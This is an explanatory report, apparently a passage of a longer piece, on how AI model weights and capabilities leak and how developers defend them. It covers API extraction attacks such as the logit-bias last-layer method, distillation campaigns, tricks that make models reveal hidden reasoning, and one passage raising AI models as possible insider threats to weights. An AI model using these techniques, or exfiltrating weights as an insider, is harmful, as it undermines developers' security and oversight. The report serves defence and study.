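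Neither incident gave anyone the weights. Claude Code is a program that runs on a customer's computer and sends requests to a model on Anthropic's servers. Competitors could learn from the exposed code how Anthropic had designed the product and what some of its plans were, but they could not use the code to run Claude. The Chinese firms were trying to learn from the model's answers.

In April, Fortune (2026) reported a claim that outsiders had used Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had offered to only about 40 companies so they could improve their security before a wider release. Anthropic said it was investigating the claim, which involved the systems of one of its suppliers. David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at those companies probably had access.

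An outsider with this kind of access can use a model that is good at hacking to do harm, but the model's developer can still cut off that access.

OpenAI's case in October 2026 concerned reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before it answers. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Xint found a flaw in how OpenAI handled compaction, which shortens a long session so the model can continue it. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another. This could make it cheaper to train a rival model on OpenAI's models, but it did not expose their weights.

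Other intruders get only messages or documents. In 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had read discussions on an internal OpenAI forum early in 2023 but had not reached the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Such discussions can still reveal algorithmic insights.

*Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers who breached Fireworks also read chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of the workspaces at Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. Fireworks had found no evidence that the attackers read questions and answers passing through its live service, so the transcripts may have come from stored data.

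### Models on other people's hardware

Some customers run a model on their own servers, often because they can't send medical or financial records to another company. The developer then has to give them a working copy of the weights, as Mistral did. Each customer adds employees, administrators and suppliers who might copy the file, and the developer usually can't see what happens on those machines.

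Models that run on phones, cars and cameras are especially exposed because anyone can buy the hardware. A model on the device answers faster than one in a distant data centre and keeps the user's data private. But the device needs the weights to calculate an answer, and a determined owner can inspect its storage and memory. Zheng, Li and Ding (2026) note in *MirageNet* that unless the developer adds protection, everything about the model is open to anyone posing as an ordinary user.

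Many app developers have added none. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Zhichuang Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app stores. Of the apps that contained machine learning models, 41% did not protect them at all, so anyone who downloaded the app could take the model from its files. The researchers also tried to extract models from apps that did use encryption or other protection, and succeeded with 66% of them using fairly simple techniques. If that rate held for all the protected apps, someone could take the models from about 80% of the apps:

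41% + (59% × 66%) ≈ 80%

Most of the extracted models were commercial products for tasks such as recognising faces or reading bank cards. The study predates the language models that now run on phones, and developers may now protect their models better.

Phone hardware makes better protection difficult. A phone's processor may have a small isolated area that its owner can't read, but this area is too slow and has too little memory to run a large model. Zheng and colleagues describe systems that scramble the weights and use the isolated area only to store the information needed to unscramble them. One system changed just 0.002% of the weights to save time. Other researchers then found they could identify the changed weights in schemes of this kind and retrain only those to get a nearly perfect copy.

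Trade secret law generally allows reverse engineering, so a developer might also have to rely on its licence terms to stop people from extracting the weights.

Developers limit the damage by putting only small models on phones. The language model that Apple described for its devices in 2025 has about 3 billion weights, stored at roughly two bits each, so it takes up less than a gigabyte. Someone who extracted it would have a far weaker model than the ones leading companies keep in their data centres.

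## How can a model be copied through its answers?

A customer who can only send questions to a model never receives its weights. But the model uses them to calculate every answer, so the answers contain some information about the weights. An outsider can use the answers to work out the weights, which is called model extraction, or to train a second model that behaves similarly, which is called distillation. Researchers have extracted only a small part of any large commercial language model. Distillation works much better, and in September 2026 the American government accused six Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale.

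### Working out the weights

The early targets were much simpler than language models. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that they could recover models from prediction services run by Amazon and a smaller company, BigML. These services gave a confidence score with each prediction, and with those scores, some models could be copied using school algebra.

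Suppose a lender's model predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan. It calculates a score from income (x₁) and debt (x₂), then turns the score into a probability:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

An outsider who sees p can work out all three of the model's numbers with three questions, by reversing the second formula to get s = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). If an applicant with no income and no debt gets a probability of 27%, the score is about −1, so b = −1. Setting income to 1 raises the probability to 73%, a score of 1, so w₁ = 2. Setting debt to 1 instead lowers it to 12%, a score of −2, so w₂ = −1.

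Tramèr and colleagues also found a way to map decision trees, models made of a series of simple tests. Hiding the confidence scores made the attacks less effective but did not stop them, because an attacker could still train a copy on the predictions alone.

This algebra doesn't work on a whole language model, which passes its input through many layers of more complicated calculations. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) found in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that it works on the last layer. By that point the model has condensed its input text into a few thousand hidden values. The last layer multiplies these by a grid of weights to score every token in the model's vocabulary (about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4).

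A toy model with two hidden values, a and b, and a vocabulary of four tokens shows the weakness. Its last layer calculates the four scores as a, b, a + b and 2a + b. Three prompts might give:

| Hidden values (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 7 |
| 5, 0 | 5, 0, 5, 10 |

The third list of scores is twice the second minus the first. Any later list will also be a combination of the first two, because the model computes every list from only two hidden values. An outsider who notices this pattern can conclude that there are two hidden values without seeing either. If there were three, the third list would almost certainly not be a combination of the first two, and the outsider could start predicting only at the fourth.

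Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with 2,048 hidden values. Each list of scores added new information until they had collected about 2,048 lists, and after that none did. Rounding errors make the cut-off slightly unclear, so their method estimated 2,047 hidden values.

The same lists reveal the layer's weights, with one ambiguity. Doubling every weight and halving every hidden value would leave the scores unchanged, so an attacker can't tell those two layers apart. Changes to the weights can also offset other ways of rescaling and mixing the hidden values.

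Commercial APIs did not show every token's score, so the researchers collected the scores a few at a time. OpenAI's API gave the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bonus, called a logit bias, to the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers gave a large bonus to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside a fixed reference token. They compared the four with the reference token, subtracted the bonus, and repeated this with the next four.

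| OpenAI model | Hidden values | Cost of finding that number | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had agreed to the experiment and confirmed all five numbers, but asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers recovered the full layer only for ada and babbage, and then deleted the data.

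The last layer is a small part of a model, and nobody could run the model with that layer alone. In the largest version of Meta's LLaMA, it has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total. However, the number of hidden values gives a rough idea of a model's overall size, which several leading companies keep secret.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Among other defences, Carlini and colleagues suggested refusing requests that both add a bonus and ask for probabilities, since the attack costs about ten times as much without the combination. Removing the bonus altogether would be safer, but developers have legitimate uses for it, such as controlling which words a model can write. The researchers saw no obvious way to get past the last layer, because the calculations before it don't combine their inputs in simple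 proportions. They did not expect anyone to copy an entire commercial model this way.

### Training a student on a teacher's answers

Distillation avoids the problem by leaving the original weights alone. A developer sends prompts to a strong model, the teacher, discards the poor answers, and trains another model, the student, to give high probability to the rest. The loss for one answer is:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

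Here x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the T tokens of the teacher's answer. The term p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token after reading the prompt and the answer so far. The sign Σ adds up the logarithms for all T tokens. Training changes the student's weights to lower L, as it does when a model learns from human-written text.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, and the teacher's answer has two tokens, "Paris" and a marker that ends the answer. An untrained student gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25 and then gives the end marker 0.8:

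L = −(ln 0.25 + ln 0.8) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.80

After some training it gives them 0.9 and 0.95:

L = −(ln 0.9 + ln 0.95) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.08

The teacher's weights don't appear in the formula, so the student can have a different size and architecture. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. They have an advantage over outsiders because they can train the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible token, not just the token it chose.

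### What a student gains

A student model that is already capable doesn't need many examples. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes a November 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and ended up with 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train a 72-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is paying for a difficult answer once and then using it repeatedly.

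A student model learns more if it sees the teacher's reasoning trace as well as its answers, because the trace shows which approaches the teacher tried and where it corrected itself. Anthropic trained students on the output of Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许). Students that saw the complete traces solved 80.4% of the programming problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, compared with 71.8% for students that saw only summaries. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security, in which students also learned more from exact traces than from summaries.

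These comparisons may exaggerate how much protection a summary gives. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually test a student immediately after distillation, while a real competitor would keep training it. When they added reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct results, some defences that had looked effective stopped working. Students trained on material easily available from current APIs improved their reasoning as much as students trained on the full hidden traces. OpenAI's students with exact traces still did better after some reinforcement learning, but OpenAI describes that training as lightweight. How long the advantage lasts probably depends on how much further training the competitor can afford.

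Distillation gives the competitor only part of what the teacher can do. The student copies behaviour on the kinds of prompt its developer sent and may do badly on others. The student's developer also learns little about how the teacher's developer collected data or designed the training, so the algorithmic insights mostly stay secret. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

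A student model may not inherit its teacher's refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives this as a reason to treat distillation as a security problem, because a student could acquire a teacher's dangerous skills without the restrictions on them. The argument is plausible, since a competitor chooses which answers to train on and can leave out the refusals. But the competitor can also add its own safeguards, so a distilled model isn't necessarily less safe.

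### The accusations against Chinese companies

Suspicions about Chinese developers go back to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to the American law and policy site Just Security.

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made similar accusations early in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that executives from both companies also told a US House committee that they had detected distillation from China. Google's threat researchers found attempts to extract the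 abilities of its Gemini models and said that such attacks had increased over the previous year.

If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long, the 16 million answers in Anthropic's figure contain roughly 16 billion tokens. At $15 per million tokens, they would have cost $240,000, which is very little for a company training a leading model. They would make up only about 0.05% of the 30 trillion tokens that such a company might use in the main part of training. The answers can therefore add to ordinary training but can't replace it, though a small amount of excellent material can improve a model a great deal at the end of training.

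In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, repeated the accusation in a memo. He also argued that the distilled models' abilities might not last as companies got better at blocking distillation. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

On September 8, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

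They describe an organised supply chain in which the companies reached the models through official APIs, cloud providers and resellers that hide who is asking. The companies also got around bans on Chinese customers through a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations". To save money, they bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When an American company blocked one route, the Chinese companies' software automatically switched to another.

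The advisory alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. It also alleges that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own programming and tried to trick it into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

But the dates in the DeepSeek entry conflict. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, while GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models, but then the stated period is wrong. They also list GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI had released that model's weights for anyone to use. The entries for both companies name models and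 skills without giving the evidence behind them. These problems don't disprove the accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on every detail.

The agencies' most ambitious claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. A US official similarly told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, telling Reuters that distillation was one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

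Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, they said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The technique is standard, as Anthropic agrees, but the accusation is about false accounts and forbidden uses. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict distillation in their terms, though whether learning from a model's answers is unlawful in itself remains unsettled.

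Reuters' own evidence comes from more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. It supports the view that Chinese organisations widely use American models' answers, and that the Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for industry. Much of this work was public. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba's researchers described using OpenAI's models to generate training material in other languages, scoring the results, and training smaller models on them.

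It is much harder to say how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without the American models' answers, which only the developers could do. Denain and Wu found that Z.ai and MiniMax spent most of their research computing budgets on work other than final training runs, which suggests that they do a good deal besides distillation. Some of that money could have paid for experiments with distilled data, but a company that could simply copy its rivals would have little reason to spend so much. The public evidence therefore fits the "one factor among several" account better than the agencies' claim about the core, although distillation could still be an important factor.

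### Closing accounts and limiting use

A developer's business is answering questions, so it can't stop distillation by refusing everyone and has to identify the customers who are collecting training material. The agencies advise companies to look for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that immediately hit their limits, and ordinary accounts with as much traffic as a large business.

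Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after an attack began, according to 许. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-written news summary, reports that OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands a week. These counts reflect the companies' effort more than their success, because a distiller can replace a closed account. How quickly an account is closed matters more, since one closed within two hours provides much less material than one open for a month.

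Honest customers can trigger the same alarms. For example, a start-up whose app suddenly becomes popular may also open a new account and use it at full capacity. Neither company's figures include the number of closed accounts that belonged to honest customers.

A usage limit on each account low enough to stop the distillers would also stop many paying customers. Anthropic's 16 million exchanges came from 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each, and a programmer could easily ask that many questions in a few weeks. Carlini and colleagues found a similar problem with limits as a defence against model extraction. To stop attackers from spreading their questions over many accounts, a company would have to pool records of what all its users ask, at some risk to those users' privacy.

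Anthropic applies stricter limits to accounts that repeatedly try to extract Claude's reasoning. Since September 24, 2026, it has also charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided the safeguard wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. This makes repeated attempts expensive, but an honest customer who sends 100,000 requests a month could pay for nearly 100 that were blocked by mistake.

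### Hiding the reasoning

The best measurements companies have published concern attempts to keep reasoning traces secret. Many models now show customers only a summary of the trace, but distillers try to get the models to reveal the full version. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began in early July 2026. The operators manipulated exchanges with the models so that they reproduced reasoning that should have stayed hidden, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

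One common trick is to edit an earlier conversation and then ask the model to explain or translate its reasoning. Anthropic responded by stopping new API accounts from editing Claude's past context in its latest models. It also keeps older models from reading newer models' reasoning traces, so that people can't use the older models to get around the stronger protection. A separate program blocks requests for the reasoning, including requests to translate it into another language or put it inside special tags. OpenAI's API discards the hidden reasoning that follows an edited message, and OpenAI checks for leaked reasoning in the instructions its models send to other software.

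Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure covers reasoning tokens, not all the answers that distillers collect.

OpenAI tested its defences by attacking its own models. Attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to DoNews. Even at 0.2%, a million attempts would yield 2,000 traces, if OpenAI allowed that many. Such tests also cover only the attacks their designers thought of, and in October security researchers reported a flaw that exposed OpenAI's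 reasoning traces by a different route.

The more serious doubt is whether a student model learns less when less reasoning is extracted. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence probably won't work if it reveals enough to reconstruct a trace approximately. A student can start from a summary and the final answer, then fill in much of the rest through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's and OpenAI's extraction figures don't settle this, because they measure how much reasoning gets out, not how well the resulting students perform. Hiding the traces still makes distillers spend more on further training, which matters if they are short of chips.

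Hiding reasoning traces also has drawbacks for customers. O'Shei argues that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them, because a trace is often the first sign that a model has gone wrong on a long task. A customer who sees this sign can stop the model before it deletes the wrong files. A summary helps less if it leaves out the step where the mistake happened. Developers who use Claude have also had to update some of their software to fit the new rules on past context.

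Anthropic gave up what it called meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. At an average price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $5 million. That is small beside the company's computing bill of nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but 许 reports Anthropic's complaint that the incentives still discourage blocking distillers, because defences cost money and distillers are paying customers.

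### Sharing warnings and altering answers

A distiller who finds Claude well protected can move to a competitor's model. The agencies found that Chinese companies spread their requests over several providers so that no single provider would see the whole campaign. An American developer might notice a few hundred unusual accounts and see little cause for concern, while a cloud company and two other developers each notice a few hundred more. If they compared payment details, network addresses and the wording of prompts, they could recognise that the accounts belonged to one operation.

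OpenAI already shares signs of attacks with other companies, according to DoNews. It is hard to separate the effect of sharing from that of the companies' other defences, and the published reductions in extraction come from changes each company made to its own models and API. Sharing also exposes customer information to more companies. Payment details and network addresses reveal less than prompts, which may contain business plans or medical questions. A mistaken warning could get an honest customer banned by several companies at once.

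The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers so that a student model learns less from them. A company could remove useful steps from an explanation or rephrase it to make it harder to learn from. Unlike a ban, this doesn't prompt the distiller to open another account. But the agencies note that Chinese companies have sophisticated ways of testing answers for such countermeasures, and Javaheri and colleagues' results suggest that further training can undo some of the damage.

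Altered answers could also be worse for an honest customer than a ban, since the customer might never find out. Suppose a company has 10 million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones. Its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts, or 21,600, and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the honest ones, or 10,000. Nearly a third of the flagged accounts then belong to honest customers:

10,000 ÷ (10,000 + 21,600) ≈ 32%

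If the company blocked these customers, they could complain and get their access back. If it quietly gave them worse answers, they might put faulty code into a product or follow weaker advice while paying the full price. The company could reduce the harm by altering only the explanation and leaving the final answer correct, but a student model could still learn from that answer.

Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences could work better if they looked at whole batches of requests together. Fifty thousand requests for worked solutions to programming problems, sorted by topic and difficulty, look like an attempt to build a training set, even though any one of them would look innocent. A company that waited for such a pattern would disturb fewer honest customers, but it would have answered many of the requests before it could be sure.

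## What keeps the weights inside the company?

Blocking distillation may lead determined rivals to try to steal Claude's weights instead, because it makes learning from its answers harder. Anthropic expects this, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's assessment of the risks of its own models.

The file's size helps protect it, because a connection that can carry answers of a few kilobytes can be far too slow to carry two terabytes.

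### RAND's five security levels

RAND set out five levels of security for model weights, each building on the one below to stop a stronger attacker. It took a similar approach in its later work on algorithmic insights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including those who attack many targets at random | Encrypted weights, a second proof of identity besides the password, logs of who opens sensitive files |
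| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, physical security keys for logging in, tracking of copies, tests by outside experts |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Central storage, approval by several people, interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, limits on output built into the hardware, confidential computing, no personal devices near the machines |
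| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network for weights that aren't serving customers, supervised access for everyone, only the most reliable suppliers |

The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice, applied everywhere without gaps. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks for a company at that level. From SL3 upwards, RAND assumes that an attacker may already have a login or know of a software flaw that the defenders have missed. A company therefore needs several independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If four independent layers each had a 20% chance of failing, all four would fail 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). But layers that rely on the same software or the same administrator can fail together, in which case the extra layers add little protection.

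The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Strong measures in one area don't make up for weak ones in another. Excellent software security won't stop a bribed technician from copying the weights onto a portable drive, so a company needs some defence against each way they could get out.

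### Fewer copies and fewer people

A company has many copies of a model's weights, from versions saved during training to those that serve customers, and a thief needs only one, so they can target the least protected. At SL2 a company keeps its weights on servers and monitors where the copies are, and at SL3 it stores them centrally on machines used for nothing else.

In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers' own computers, including laptops, still sometimes held weights. She co-leads a group of about 40 people who want to make SL5 possible for American AI companies.

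RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be able to read the weights. Some insisted on the low tens. Others thought that such a small number was unnecessary or unworkable. An invented figure shows why the number matters. Suppose that each person with access has a 1% chance per year of falling for a trick, taking a bribe or losing control of their computer to a hacker. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is:

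- with 500 people: 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%
- with 20 people: 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Eighteen per cent is still a lot for a file worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A company can reduce it by requiring a second person's approval, so that one stolen login or one dishonest employee isn't enough to get the weights. Anthropic (2026) describes plans for such a system in the published history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous AI capabilities. The plans, which date from October 2024, would require anyone who wanted access to the weights to use a hardware security key, give a reason and get another employee's approval. Access would be temporary, with as few permissions as possible.

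Requiring a second person's approval helps less if that person approves every request out of habit. A hacker who controls the approval software may not need anyone's consent.

### Interfaces that don't hand over the file

Most work with a model doesn't require reading its weights, so employees at SL3 use a program that lets them ask the model questions, fine-tune it or measure its performance, but has no command for copying the weights. The program is meant to stop someone with permission to use the model, or a hacker using that person's login, from copying them.

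RAND thinks good interfaces can ease the dispute over how many people should have access to the weights, because they let hundreds of people use a model whose weights only a few can read. The interface has to be simple, with as little outside code as possible, since a flaw in it could expose the weights. But scientists who study how a model works internally may need to examine the weights themselves, so a company has to build them special tools or make exceptions.

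### Slowing the file down

A company can also limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, take about 4.4 hours to copy at one gigabit per second. At ten megabits per second they take about 18.5 days:

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1,600,000 seconds

Compression can shorten these times, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) show in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

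A slow transfer gives the company more time to notice it, so the limit is of little use without monitoring. If monitoring had a 10% chance per day of spotting the theft, it would catch a 4.4-hour transfer about 2% of the time and an 18.5-day transfer about 86% of the time.

Ten megabits per second is enough for roughly 300,000 tokens of text per second, at about four bytes per token. A large service needs far more, especially if it also produces images and video, and its developer sometimes has to send the weights to a new data centre. Raising the limit on outgoing data to meet these needs also lets a thief copy the weights out faster.

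RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting network traffic. Some considered it extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others considered it ineffective and very disruptive. At security level 4 (SL4), RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, because an intruder who controls the software could switch off a limit set in software. Limiting network traffic doesn't stop anyone from carrying a drive out of the building.

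### Watching insiders and locking rooms

An insider-threat programme deals with people who already have authorised access. The company trains its staff to recognise and report suspicious behaviour, and looks for unusual access to sensitive files. At SL4, it also occasionally tests employees' integrity. Google's systems recorded Linwei Ding's uploads, but he continued for almost a year, so recording activity doesn't protect files unless someone acts on the records.

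Anthropic's 2024 plans included decoys, such as files of fake weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so any attempt is a clear warning. An engineer who opens the real weights at midnight, by contrast, may just be fixing a fault.

Thiergart argues that companies should also treat their AI models as possible insiders. Models now write code and run programs on the same computers that store the weights, and she thinks they could pose threats that security teams have never dealt with.

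Guards and locked doors protect against physical theft. At SL3 the company also searches its premises for intruders and hidden devices, and at SL4 it keeps unauthorised devices away from the machines. At SL5 it disconnects its stored weights from every outside network and controls transfers so tightly that even authorised staff can't take large amounts of data out of the room.

This isolation can't cover every copy, because a model that answers customers needs some connection to them. RAND therefore exempts the copies in commercial use and recommends developing a sealed device that would run the model without releasing its weights. Banks already use similar devices to guard encryption keys. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could serve customers at all under SL5.

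In May 2026, Anthropic said its early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, which is when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, had included research projects on unusually strong security, with a first deadline that month. The company moved the deadline to September 30 so that it could work on more general improvements first.

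### Encrypting a model while it runs

Encryption protects the weights on a disk or on their way across a network, but the machine has to decrypt them to run the model because the chip needs the actual numbers. On rented machines, the cloud company's administrators might then be able to read the weights in memory, which confidential computing is meant to prevent.

The owner encrypts the weights before sending them to the rented machine and keeps the key. When the machine starts in its protected mode, the hardware computes a short code from the software it has loaded, and any change to the software would change the code. The chip signs a report containing this code, using a secret that its manufacturer built in. The owner's key server checks the signature and compares the code with the codes of approved software. It releases the key only if the signature is valid and the code matches, and the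 machine then decrypts the weights inside the protected area. Engineers call this check attestation.

Jain and colleagues explain that Nvidia's version encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the graphics chips (GPUs) that run the model, and between GPUs in the same protected group. It doesn't encrypt the weights in the GPU's memory, because the chip reads them continuously and decrypting them each time would slow it down too much. Access controls stop other software from reading them there.

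The owner no longer has to trust the cloud company's administrators, or the software that divides a server among its customers. The owner still has to trust the chip makers, who design the protection, write its built-in software and control the signing secrets. It also has to trust its own staff and code. If an approved program has a flaw that lets outsiders read the weights, the key server will still release the key to it.

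The published weaknesses mostly involve physical access to the machine. In 2025, several academic research groups showed that attaching equipment to a server's memory could get past the protections in Intel's and AMD's processors. One group obtained the secret keys used to sign the reports, which let it fake the evidence a key server relies on, including for Nvidia's GPUs. Intel and AMD don't design these products to withstand physical attacks of this kind, so a company that rents machines still depends on the cloud provider to secure its data centers and hire trustworthy staff.

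Confidential computing is also limited in how much hardware it can cover. The largest protected group that Jain and colleagues mention is a single rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Traffic between racks isn't covered, and one machine that doesn't support confidential computing leaves a gap. They put the slowdown at roughly 10–20% and report that most models in commercial use run without it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next big step for weight security, but in mid-2024 RAND judged that it wasn't ready for commercial use.

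### Shuffling the weights in memory

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to make a copy of a GPU's memory less useful. Software normally stores a model's weights in long stretches, one layer after another, so someone who copies the memory can work out which numbers belong together. CloakLM loads the layers in a random order and scatters their pieces across the memory. The serving software keeps a map of the pieces, so the model still works normally. CloakLM also sends meaningless traffic between the processor and the GPU, which slows any attempt to copy the memory over that connection.

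The researchers tested CloakLM by attacking their own machines. They assumed that the attacker knew the model's architecture and had one correct answer to check a reconstruction against. They rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model from copied memory in about eight hours without CloakLM, but couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time with it. The meaningless traffic raised the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, which is still short for a thief who can already copy the memory.

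The researchers also studied an attacker who listens to the connection while the weights load. They didn't have the special hardware for this, so they simulated it, using a small model that sorts inputs into two groups. The stolen copy's accuracy fell from about 90% to about 50%, the same as guessing.

CloakLM caused no measurable delay once the model was answering questions. Loading took about 9 seconds longer for a model with 8 billion weights and 36 for one with 30 billion. Each reshuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. Reshuffling once every 1,000 to 1,500 processing steps barely affected performance, but more frequent reshuffles slowed the service.

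These are good results against existing attacks, with much less overhead than confidential computing. But Jain and colleagues say they will have succeeded if rebuilding the model costs more than training an equivalent one from scratch, and eight hours of failed attempts don't show that it does. An intelligence service could spend months on the same copied memory and design an attack for shuffled weights. Researchers have designed one for the partly scrambled weights on phones that Zheng and colleagues describe.

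CloakLM also depends on the machine's software being secure. An intruder who takes control of the operating system can read the map and put the weights back in order. CloakLM would therefore work better as an addition to confidential computing than as a replacement for it.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they do

Anthropic has published the most detail. Since May 2025 it has protected its most capable models under a standard called ASL-3. In a report that month, it explained that the standard is partly meant to prevent weight theft. ai.rud.is lists ten controls from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, including limits on outgoing traffic, approval by two people for access to the weights, hardware security keys and a rule that only approved software may run. Administrators with special powers over the cloud systems must log in again every hour.

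Anthropic removed the caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version and didn't say which six, so outsiders can't tell, for example, whether the traffic limit covers every machine that holds weights. The company has a reasonable motive, since a list of exceptions would help a thief.

ASL-3 is meant to stop criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It isn't meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that exploit new combinations of unknown software flaws. Anthropic narrowed the standard on May 14, 2025, about a week before first applying it. The earlier wording excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. The new wording excludes all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders a state has recruited or coerced. ASL-3 is therefore narrower than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name.

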